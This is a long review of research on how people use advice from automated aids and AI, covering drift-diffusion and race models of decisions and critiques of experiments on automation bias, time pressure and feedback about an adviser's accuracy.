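Two versions of the model are common in research on advice. The drift-diffusion model has a single running total that wanders between two thresholds, one for each answer, so evidence for orange is also evidence against blue. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, and it is higher for easier cases. The linear ballistic accumulator has a separate total for each answer. Each total rises in a straight line, and the first to reach its threshold decides the answer. Errors occur because the starting points and speeds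 vary from case to case. Both versions also include "non-decision time" for taking in the display and pressing a key.

Advice could enter such a process in four places:

| What the advice changes | How it works | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The total starts closer to the advised answer | Answers that agree with the advice get faster, and the others slower |
| Rate | The advice keeps adding evidence for its answer, or keeps holding back the other one | Depends on which of the two it does |
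| Threshold | The person demands more or less evidence before giving any answer | All answers get slower or faster |
| Direct trigger | The advice alone is enough to set off the response | Very fast answers that match the advice, whatever the case looks like |

A change in the starting point and a change in the rate can produce the same share of wrong answers. Response times help tell them apart, because a head start affects the quickest answers most, while a change in the rate also affects slow ones. In the race version, a head start for one answer is mathematically the same as a lower threshold for that answer.

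### A worked example

In the drift-diffusion model, the chance of an error is

P(error) = (e^(−2vz) − e^(−2va)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2va))

where v is the drift rate, a is the distance between the two thresholds, and z is the distance from the starting point to the threshold for the wrong answer. The formula assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time.

Let v be 0.5 and a be 2. Without advice, the person starts midway between the two answers, so z is 1 and the error rate is 27%. If wrong advice moves the starting point to 60% of the way from the correct answer to the wrong one, z falls to 0.8 and the error rate rises to 36%.

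Suppose a time limit makes the person halve the distance between the thresholds. Unaided decisions then take about a quarter as long on average. The person errs in 38% of cases without advice, and in 48% if wrong advice again moves the starting point to 60% of the way from the correct threshold to the wrong one.

| Threshold separation | How far advice moves the start | Errors without advice | Errors with wrong advice | Errors with right advice |
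|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no hurry) | 0.2 | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| 1 (time limit) | 0.1 (still 60% of the way) | 38% | 48% | 29% |
| 1 (time limit) | 0.2 (same distance as before) | 38% | 59% | 20% |

Wrong advice adds 9 percentage points of error without a time limit and 10 with one, so time pressure barely changes its effect. People follow wrong advice on 36% of cases when unhurried and 48% when rushed, but haste alone accounts for about 11 points of that 12-point increase. A researcher who didn't also test rushed people without advice couldn't detect this, and might conclude that time pressure had increased automation bias.

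In the last row, the advice moves the starting point as far as it did without the time limit. But it adds 21 points of error, more than twice as much as before, because the same shift covers a larger share of the shorter path to a decision.

A rational person would behave as in the last row. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a total that is x away from the midpoint corresponds to log odds of 2vx, so a shift of 0.2 is the right response to an adviser that is accurate 55% of the time. The adviser's accuracy does not depend on the time pressure the person is under. Someone who trusts the advice equally with and without time pressure will therefore be swayed more by it under time pressure, whether the advice is right or wrong. If wrong advice has a larger effect under a time limit, that does not by itself show that the limit made people more gullible.

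An adviser that is right 93% of the time would justify a shift of 2.6. This is larger than the distance to either threshold in the example, so an ideal user with these thresholds would respond after reading the advice alone.

The same head start matters less when the evidence is strong. If v were 2 and the thresholds were 2 apart, wrong advice that moved the start to 60% of the way from the right answer's threshold to the wrong one's would raise errors only from 2% to 4%. *Rule-based and stimulus-based cues bias auditory decisions* describes this pattern in people judging tones. One kind of cue biased both their answers and their speed in its favour, and this bias shrank as the tones became clearer against the background noise.

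### Advice that holds back the other answer

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, built a model of this kind for a machine adviser in air traffic control. Over two days, each of their 24 participants made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close to each other. On half of the trials, the display also showed a recommendation from an aid that was right 90% of the time. Participants had eight seconds to answer and learned about each mistake immediately.

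The model is a race between two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". What people see of the aircraft and the advice they receive each speed up one total and slow down the other. Strickland and colleagues call these effects "excitation" and "inhibition", respectively.

A simplified race without randomness shows how inhibition and excitation differ. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the total for the right answer rises by 1 per second, so it finishes in 2 seconds. Wrong advice that inhibits this total might slow it to 0.8 per second. It would then take 2.5 seconds, giving the wrong answer's total a better chance of finishing first. Right advice that works by inhibition slows only the wrong answer's total, which prevents some errors, but the right answer still takes 2 seconds. If advice worked by excitation, right advice would also make right answers faster.

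The results look like inhibition. The comparison trials in this table are ones without advice that had matching aircraft.

| | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy without | Time for right answers with advice | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Advice wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, while wrong advice made them less accurate and slowed their correct answers by almost half a second. Strickland and colleagues fitted the full model and found evidence of both processes, though inhibition was much stronger. Advice had little effect on thresholds. At a reviewer's suggestion, they also tested whether people took in the advice first and got a head start from it, but found no support for this.

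Advice that excites the recommended answer can trigger a response without any evidence from the aircraft. If advice only inhibits the other answer, people still have to look at the aircraft before they can respond. Consistent with this, participants with stronger inhibition gained more accuracy from the aid, and those with stronger excitation lost more accuracy when it was wrong.

People may not generally use advice this way. The experiment encouraged participants to be suspicious of the aid, because accepting a wrong recommendation cost nine times as much as rejecting a right one. Someone who copied the aid on every trial would have earned no bonus. Participants did not know the exact penalties, but the instructions warned them that accepting wrong advice would cost substantially more than rejecting right advice. They were also about as accurate on their own as the aid was, so they had less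 reason to defer to it than people whose adviser is more accurate than they are.

The model also kept each participant's non-decision time the same with and without advice, although reading a recommendation presumably takes time. If correct advice saved people a tenth of a second on the decision but took a tenth of a second to read, their total time would not change, and the model would underestimate excitation.

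The eight-second limit also put people under little pressure. They usually answered in about two seconds and ran out of time on only 0.17% of trials. The experiment therefore shows how advice affects decisions that take about two seconds, but not how it affects people who have less time than they need.

### When the adviser becomes a trigger

In a follow-up experiment, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022, *Automated decision aids*) used the same kind of air traffic task to compare aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. The 95% aid had larger effects on people's answers and response times, and people trusted it more. In the model, people treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the 95% aid's recommendations (excitation).

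A rational person would change in this direction. But people did not simply follow even the 95% aid. They sometimes gave the right answer when its advice was wrong, and took longer to do so than on matching trials without an aid. "Trigger" therefore describes one end of a scale, and the experiment does not show that people had reached it.

People who reported more trust in the aid also accumulated more evidence directly from its advice. This suggests how trust could turn into reliance within a second or two, without a deliberate decision to defer. In the first experiment, trust was not significantly correlated with how much the aid helped or harmed people, but that experiment had only 24 participants, which is few for a correlation.

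According to the 2026 guide, people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when the aid is better. The guide also reanalyses an experiment by Boag and colleagues in which people judged aircraft conflicts with and without an aid. In some blocks, they also had to press a different key when they saw certain call signs. Removing both excitation and inhibition from the model made it fit much worse, so the advice affected the decisions.

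The evidence on how it did so was less clear. In the blocks with the extra task, the data favoured inhibition over no inhibition by a factor of more than 500. In the ordinary blocks, this factor was 1.001, which is no evidence either way, although another test in the guide favoured inhibition. Excitation was weak throughout, and weaker when people had to watch for call signs. Strickland and colleagues consider this a sensible adjustment because advice that hurries people to an answer leaves less time to notice a call sign.

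### Time pressure and the head start

*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, compared hurried with unhurried decisions, which none of these air traffic experiments did. Seventy-four participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and participants had either enough time or too little.

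In the drift-diffusion model that van Rossum fitted, advice acted mainly by moving the starting point towards agreement. This head start was larger for the better advice and under time pressure. In the air traffic results, by contrast, advice changed the rate at which evidence accumulated, and there was no support for a head start. The tasks, incentives and models also differed, so it is hard to know which of these explains the discrepancy.

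The effect of time pressure depended on who was giving the advice:

- When people had enough time, they leaned away from the AI that was right 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this aversion.
- Time pressure did not make people rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time.
- With a human adviser, time pressure significantly increased agreement only when the advice was of the better kind.

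Tending to go against an adviser that is right 60% of the time is worse than ignoring it, because its answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Time pressure seems to have reduced this mistake with the weaker AI. The thesis does not support the idea that people in a hurry defer to whatever a machine tells them.

A larger head start under time pressure is also hard to interpret. If the starting point is measured as a share of the distance between the thresholds, the shift of 0.2 in the worked example is a tenth without a time limit and a fifth with one. The head start looks twice as large even though the person gives the advice the same credit.

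Other researchers at Utrecht also compared AI with human advice, but found that the threshold differed. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople to look at X-rays and press one of two keys to agree or disagree with advice about whether a bone was broken. Participants saw a message to hurry if they took too long. The delay before it appeared was unpredictable, to keep them from learning a fixed deadline.

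In the first experiment, people took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice than to advice from "other participants". In the second, they took 47 milliseconds longer than with advice from "radiologists". Van Maanen and colleagues attribute the delay to a higher decision threshold for AI advice, meaning that people were more cautious with it, and found no clear difference in how quickly evidence accumulated. People in the first experiment agreed with the AI about as often as with other participants, so acceptance rates alone would not have revealed any aversion.

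The slower responses are well supported, but the evidence that a higher threshold explains them is weaker. In the second experiment, the probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice ranged from 31% to 83% depending on the type of trial and the answer, where 50% would mean no difference. The model also let thresholds depend on whether the advice was right. In the first experiment, the estimated threshold for agreeing with AI advice was much lower when the advice was wrong (2.8) than when it was right (3.9). People could not have set their thresholds this way without already knowing which advice was wrong, which is why Strickland and colleagues ruled out thresholds that depend on the true answer.

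The same problem affects the paper's finding that people started out closer to agreeing with the advice than to disagreeing. In the second experiment, the estimates show this only when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, people apparently needed more evidence to agree with it than to disagree.

### Do people use one source at a time?

All these models assume that people combine the advice with what they see in a single decision. People might instead use only one of the two on each case, which would save time when they are in a hurry.

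In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) had participants make quick judgements of length with the help of a reliable but imperfect aid. They also tested whether performance incentives, or exposure to the aid's failures during training, would encourage people to use both the aid's advice and their own perception.

The main analysis compared the whole distribution of response times across four combinations, with each of two sources of information made either quick or slow to process. If people look at one source and stop, the delay from slowing both sources equals the sum of the delays from slowing each one alone. The delays combine differently if people process both sources at once. In every condition, the response times matched a process in which people took one source at a time and stopped after the first.

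A second analysis used logistic regression to examine which information predicted people's answers. It indicated that both the aid and the lines themselves did.

Both results can be true. If someone copies the aid on half the trials and relies on their own eyes on the other half, each source will help predict their answers overall, even though they never use both on the same trial. Kneeland and Houpt suggest that people may alternate in this way. This resembles the finding by Tikhomirov and colleagues that people sometimes just defer to the aid.

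Alternating between copying the aid and ignoring it cannot explain the air traffic results. For accuracy to fall from 89% to 73% when the advice was wrong, people would have had to copy the aid on about 18% of trials. Copying it that often would have raised their accuracy to only 91% when the advice was right, but it rose to 94%. Alternating also doesn't explain why correct answers took longer when the advice was wrong, since people who ignored the aid on those trials should have been as fast as people without one. At least in that task, people must have used both the advice and their own judgment in many decisions.

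### Does advice save time?

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured whether advice makes decisions under a deadline faster, using aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. Students in Taiwan had two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, and some shapes were much harder to classify than others. The aid's suggestion appeared above the shape as they decided.

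Their measure of efficiency compares the share of responses that people have made by each moment, F(t), with and without the aid:

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid ÷ ln F(t) with the aid

If people make 50% of their responses within 0.6 seconds without the aid and 60% with it, C is 0.69 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.4. A value above 1 means the aid speeds people up, and a value below 1 means it slows them down.

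In the first experiment, which tested each aid in a separate session, efficiency did not differ significantly from 1 in most conditions. It fell below 1 when either aid gave wrong advice about an easy shape. Advice was more efficient for hard shapes than for easy ones, but even for hard shapes it did not produce a significant overall gain in speed. People also responded more slowly with the 50% aid, whose advice was useless, than they did alone.

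The second experiment mixed trials with the two aids and trials without any. Efficiency was again close to 1 when the advice was right and fell below 1 when it was wrong. Inhibition would produce this pattern, since right advice would save no time and wrong advice would delay the right answer. On average, people were slower with either aid than without one, but the 82% aid made them clearly more accurate on hard shapes. In their discussion of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues write that mixing the aids removed the effect of reliability on speed and accuracy, which contradicts the significant effects on both in their results.

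Zhang and colleagues also excluded four of the 36 participants in the first experiment because they were right less than half the time when the 82% aid gave wrong advice on hard shapes. They took this as a sign that the four were not engaging with the task. But someone who can barely tell the hard shapes apart and sensibly follows an 82% aid would produce the same pattern. The exclusion may have removed the people who relied on the aid most and were most likely to have saved time by using it.

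## Experiments on reliance under time limits

People gather weaker evidence of their own when they are hurried, so a time limit should make them follow an accurate adviser more often. In some experiments, it did. In others, their reliance did not change, or the only change was that they made more errors. Requiring less evidence before deciding would cause more errors even in people who ignored the advice.

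The term "time pressure" covers several restrictions. Some experimenters removed the picture after a few seconds but let people take as long as they wanted to answer. Others set a deadline for the answer, and others had people complete as many cases as they could before a session ended.

### Time limits that raised reliance

The idea that time pressure might correct under-reliance comes from research on simulated drones. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets with an aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when it was not.

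*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller with a highly reliable aid. Operators who had enough time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. Hurried operators tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. Those who did better must still have used what they saw themselves, because copying the aid could only match its performance. The 2013 follow-up varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when they were easy to find, which makes sense because someone who can spot a target at a glance gains little by deferring to the aid.

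Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found a similar increase when using the automation was optional. Their participants, who planned strikes by matching missiles to missions, used the automation more often when the schedule tightened, although their problem-solving strategies did not detectably change. Because the schedule tightened towards the end of the mission, growing familiarity with the automation may account for some of the increase.

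One explanation for such results is anchoring, in which people start from an answer they have been given and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes time. Suppose an AI estimates 70, and a person who thought it through would settle on 50. If they start at 70 and move down by 4 each second, they reach 50 after five seconds, but a three-second limit stops them at 58.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies the idea of anchoring to AI advice and tests it in two online experiments that varied how long people had. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, report that people with more time in these experiments accepted the AI's recommendation less and drew more on their own knowledge. But anchoring predicts this only if the advice comes first. When people answer before they see the advice, their own answer is the anchor,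 and a shortage of time should keep them closer to it.

### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied advice given after a first judgement. They showed 129 adults in the United States 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person, with no deadline for answering. They then saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a second answer without seeing the faces again. They knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

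| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Pairs on which people switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The first-answer figures are calculated from averages in the paper. Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered people's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points before they saw the advice but by only 2.2 points afterwards, so the advice made up for more than half of the loss.

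Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased reliance, because switching rose significantly as a share of all pairs. But, as they acknowledge, people who had seen the faces for only two seconds also had more wrong first answers to correct. For every 100 wrong first answers, there were about 46 switches after ten seconds of viewing, 49 after five and 48 after two, so people's willingness to give up an answer when the system disagreed seems to have changed very little.

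Time pressure also did not significantly increase the acceptance of wrong advice. On pairs where the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences are in the predicted direction, but each person saw only two such pairs at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Participants decided when to defer mainly by how sure they felt. When they called their first answer a guess, they changed it for 30% of the pairs where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they called it definite, they changed it for 6.7% in both cases. But confidence was a poor guide, because even "definite" first answers were right only 74% of the time. Participants would have done better to copy the system however sure they felt and however long they had looked.

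The researchers had previously run the experiment with an easier set of faces. The results followed the same pattern but were not statistically significant, which they thought was because people were too accurate without help.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real detection program that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

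Two other papers seem to cover the same experiment as *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the three should count as one piece of evidence. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results, which *Stuck on Suggestions* extends. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) also describes 28 experts judging 20 images twice, two weeks apart and with a timer on half of them.

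With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some of that improvement could be practice, because everyone used the AI in the second round. The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise. (The first report gives 0.49 and 0.55.)

Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one method of DNA sequencing needs in a sample. They counted a case of automation bias when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI help (7%), 19 of 280 with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

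In another 29 assessments, an expert moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one, in line with the AI. Changes that followed the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good in judging whether a sample had enough tumour cells, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. The 7% figure also understates how easily a wrong answer from the AI could mislead an expert, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong.

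It may seem odd that the experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure without its overturning more of their correct answers. But a small extra movement towards the AI seldom carries an estimate across the threshold. Suppose the true figure is 18% and the expert's first estimate is 15%:

| AI's estimate | Final estimate at a weight of 0.48 | Final estimate at a weight of 0.54 | Side of the 25% threshold |
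|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.2% | 23.1% | Right both times |
| 45% | 29.4% | 31.2% | Wrong both times |

The extra weight would change the outcome only if the AI's estimate lay between about 33.5% and 35.8%. Experts under time pressure may also give fewer correct first answers for the AI to overturn. With only 19 cases in each condition, a true difference of several percentage points could have gone undetected.

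Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made the bias more severe but not more frequent. In the overturned cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The errors varied so much from case to case (standard deviations of 21 and 17) that a gap of this size between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

Even the rise in the weight of advice is less certain than it looks, because the researchers did not use the standard formula. Theirs was

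weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that the measure ignores the direction of a difference. An expert who estimates 40% in the first round and 35% in the second, when the AI's estimate is 60%, has moved away from the AI but still gets a weight of 5 ÷ 30, or 0.17. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and hurried estimates probably vary more, which could raise the measure without any increase in reliance. A group that made both sets of estimates without the AI would have shown how much of the 0.48 and the 0.54 was ordinary inconsistency.

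A regression analysis that does take direction into account found that under time pressure the influence of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the influence of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is evidence that reliance on the AI really increased. But noisier first estimates could also contribute to this pattern, because they are less accurate predictors of what the expert would have said two weeks later.

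The experts' unaided estimates were worse with the countdown, so if they did rely more on the AI when rushed, they may have been right to. Rosbach and colleagues also report a benefit of time pressure that they did not expect. Experts followed the AI more closely when it agreed with their own mistaken first estimate, and this tendency was weaker under the countdown.

### Time limits that left reliance unchanged

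Haduong and Smith combined a time limit with financial incentives in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People judge about 55% of these reviews correctly, barely better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and then answered again. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews, and participants did not know how accurate it was.

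Participants earned $0.50 for each right answer. On eight reviews, this was the only incentive. On another eight, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and on the remaining eight, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and 30 without it, so they hurried more than they needed to.

The type of pressure had a significant effect on accuracy, which was slightly lower with the time limit. The results do not show that the limit also made people rely more on the AI, although Haduong and Smith suggest that it did. With the limit, participants who saw explanations of the AI's verdicts relied on it less when it was right, correcting fewer of their wrong first answers, and more when it was wrong, keeping fewer of their right first answers. In the regression analysis, the type of pressure did not significantly predict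 either measure of reliance.

The measures were also very imprecise. Each participant saw only four correct AI verdicts under each kind of pressure and would already have agreed with about two of them, which left about two wrong answers per person for the AI to correct. Haduong and Smith expected the threat of losing money to make people more discriminating, but it did not, and some groups became worse at resisting wrong advice.

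### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a different kind of reliance, on a chatbot that people could consult or ignore. Their theory adds AI, as "System 3", to the division between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They call adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands a specific task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator.

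The three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give accurate answers to some questions and faulty answers to others.

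Study 1 compared people who had the chatbot with people who worked alone. The first group consulted the chatbot on more than half of the trials. They were right 25 percentage points more often than people working alone when the chatbot was accurate, and 15 points less often when it was faulty. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had made errors.

If the chatbot was always right on the accurate questions and always wrong on the faulty ones, the 40-point gap means that its answer determined whether people were right on about 40% of trials. That is a large influence, given that people did not consult it on many of the other trials. But the gap does not show how carefully people examined the answers. Someone who read a faulty argument carefully and found it convincing would add as much to the gap as someone who copied the answer without reading.

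Study 2 added a time limit, which Shaw and Nave expected to increase reliance by suppressing deliberate thought. An accurate chatbot offset some of the harm that the time limit did to performance, and a faulty one still made people less accurate. The pattern from the first study therefore persisted under time pressure, but this doesn't show that time pressure increased reliance. The same pattern would appear if the chatbot misled people equally often with and without a limit.

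In Study 3, participants earned money for each right answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. Performance improved, most when the chatbot was accurate. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback may reduce surrender somewhat, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. Because participants received both payments and feedback, the study cannot separate their effects.

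Across the studies, people surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence.

These results provide little evidence about how an operator behaves when shown a machine's label on every case. Consulting a chatbot takes time, so a time limit could keep people from consulting it and also make them less critical of the answers they do get. Sorting an image into one of two categories also differs greatly from solving a reasoning problem, in which people can check an answer by working through the logic.

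### Time limits that lowered accuracy

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants had 5 or 10 seconds per bag and uncovered the image piece by piece with a mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it each participant searched. For half of the bags, a red or green circle first showed the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time.

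People given five seconds answered faster than those given ten but were worse at detecting weapons. They also searched less of the image when a bag contained no weapon. The aid lowered performance overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability. They add that even a highly reliable aid may not help screeners who are just as good without it.

The researchers also excluded three people, all from the five-second group, who either did not respond or answered without uncovering any of the image in the second half of the experiment. As in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, these exclusions may have removed some people who were simply copying the aid.

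Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, ran a simulation in which people chose which uninhabited vehicle to send on each mission by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. People used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds per decision than with 25, and reported a higher workload. Making the automation more transparent improved their accuracy but did not protect them from the effects of the shorter limit, possibly because the extra information takes time to read. The accuracy measure combines accepting correct advice with rejecting wrong advice, so the drop does not show whether hurried people followed the automation too much or too little.

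### Advice before or after a first look

An aid can also protect people from the effects of haste. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure reduced people's sensitivity when they worked without an aid, but not when they had a highly reliable one. People uncovered less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which the researchers interpret as following the aid's advice without checking it thoroughly. Yet people working with the aid always had lower sensitivity than the aid alone. So they checked too little to be much use as a safeguard, but still overruled the aid often enough to make the results worse.

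In two earlier luggage-screening experiments by the same two researchers, this protection depended on when the advice appeared. Each participant inspected X-rays of luggage under both a 4.5-second and a 9-second limit. Some had no aid, some had a highly reliable one, and some had a much less reliable one. The aid's verdict appeared before people inspected the bag in the first experiment, and after inspection but before their final decision in the second.

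The shorter limit harmed performance both with and without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came second. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The result of the first experiment is surprising because a person who copied the reliable aid would have done just as well with half the time. The participants must have kept judging the bags themselves and trusted their hasty impressions over the aid's advice, which was more likely to be right. When the advice came second, participants had already had a poor look at the bag and may have been more willing to admit that they needed help. This is a guess, and other differences may have contributed because the two orders were tested in separate experiments.

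Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in one experiment. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation at the start, some saw them only after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and some had a mixture. One timer showed participants the time left in the session, and another put pressure on them to finish each puzzle.

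In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, those who saw the recommendation at the start over-relied on it more than people in the other conditions and answered faster. There was no such difference without time pressure. This pattern is expected from anchoring, but it is hard to reconcile with the first luggage experiment, where people who saw the advice first seem to have used it too little.

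The difference may come from what participants stood to gain by saving time. A doctor who copies the AI can treat more aliens, while a luggage screener gets no extra bags by copying the aid. Suppose, for illustration, that solving a puzzle takes 40 seconds and gives the right answer 95% of the time, while copying the AI takes 10 seconds and gives the right answer 80% of the time. In 20 minutes, a doctor who solves every puzzle treats 30 aliens, 28.5 of them correctly on average. A doctor who always copies treats 120, on average 96 correctly and 24 incorrectly. Copying is the better policy unless a wrong prescription does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. A higher over-reliance rate under time pressure therefore need not be a mistake.

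An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People changed their behaviour when they first faced time pressure, and largely kept the new behaviour after the timer was removed. If habits formed under pressure carry over to unhurried cases, experiments that test the same people with long and short limits will underestimate the effect of a time limit. The face-matching, pathology and luggage experiments with 4.5- and 9-second limits all used this design.

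People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. Among people who saw a mixture of advice, those who over-relied less were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without it, but those who over-relied more were not.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a case from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the advice. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time to look at the case depended on the task. Participants tended to stick to their first answers, so a short final stage seems to have left them too little time to change their minds.

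### Why the results conflict

The most useful distinction is whether the clock was still running when people had to weigh the advice.

| Task | When the advice came | Effect of having less time |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching | After the timed look | Advice made up for more than half of the lost accuracy |
| Luggage screening, advice second | After the timed look | No loss of accuracy with an aid |
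| Luggage screening, advice first | Before the timed look | Accuracy fell with or without an aid |
| Fake reviews | After a first answer, apparently with the clock still running | Accuracy fell, with no detectable change in reliance |
| Tumour-cell estimates | With the image, under the countdown | More weight on the advice |
| Logic puzzles | At the start, under the clock | More over-reliance than in the other conditions |

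When advice arrives after the time limit for looking has passed, people have time to consider it. In both experiments of this kind, the advice undid some or all of the harm caused by the limit. Cao and colleagues found that a time limit on the final decision has the opposite effect when people have already committed to an answer.

Results are much less consistent when people have only a few seconds to both examine the case and consider the advice. Some of this variation is probably due to how much better the adviser was than the hurried person. Haste increased useful reliance in the drone experiments when targets were hard to find and the aid was excellent. There was less room for such an increase in the 2021 luggage experiment, where the aid was only moderately reliable and made performance worse overall. But this difference in ability cannot explain why people failed to benefit from a highly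 reliable aid when they received its advice before looking at the bag for 4.5 seconds.

Some of the disagreement comes only from how reliance was measured. Hurried people switched their answers on more of the face pairs mainly because they had more wrong answers to correct. A study that reported only how often people switched when they disagreed with the adviser would have found almost no effect. These differences don't show whether time limits make people accept more of an excellent adviser's rare errors. The face-matching participants saw only two of the adviser's errors at each viewing time, which is too few to tell.

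## What people learn from feedback about the adviser

People who are told the wrong accuracy for an adviser can correct their estimate from experience, but only if they find out which of its answers were wrong. In many jobs they find out late or not at all. For example, a luggage screener who lets a bag through rarely learns whether it held a knife.

Experiments differ widely in how much feedback they give participants. Case-by-case feedback shows the right answer immediately after each decision, so participants can see whether they or the adviser got it right. Summary scores give totals for a whole batch. For example, a doctor might learn that they were right on 70 of 100 scans alone and 80 with an AI, while the AI alone was right on 85. The doctor could work out that overruling the AI led to five fewer correct answers on balance, but not which scans they were wrong to overrule it on. Delayed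 feedback comes after several decisions, any of which may have caused the result. Participants who receive no feedback can only compare the adviser's opinion with their own.

### Judging an adviser by whether it agrees

An adviser's agreement with a person is some evidence that the adviser is accurate, because two good judges will agree more often than a good judge and a bad one. But how well people can judge an adviser this way depends on how well they know their own accuracy. Suppose someone sorts cases into two categories and is right 70% of the time, but believes they are right 90% of the time. An adviser that is right 93% of the time, and errs independently, will agree with them on 67% of cases (0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.07). A person who really was 90% accurate would agree that often with an adviser that was right only about 71% of the time, so the overconfident person will think the adviser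 is much less accurate than it is.

The same person can also overrate a poor adviser. For example, an adviser might be right 70% of the time and tend to be wrong on the same cases as the person, so that both are right on 60% of cases and both wrong on 20%. They would agree on 80% of cases, and the person would conclude that the adviser is right about 88% of the time. More cases would only make the person surer of both mistakes. When people see the advice before forming an opinion, some of the agreement also comes from their having followed it.

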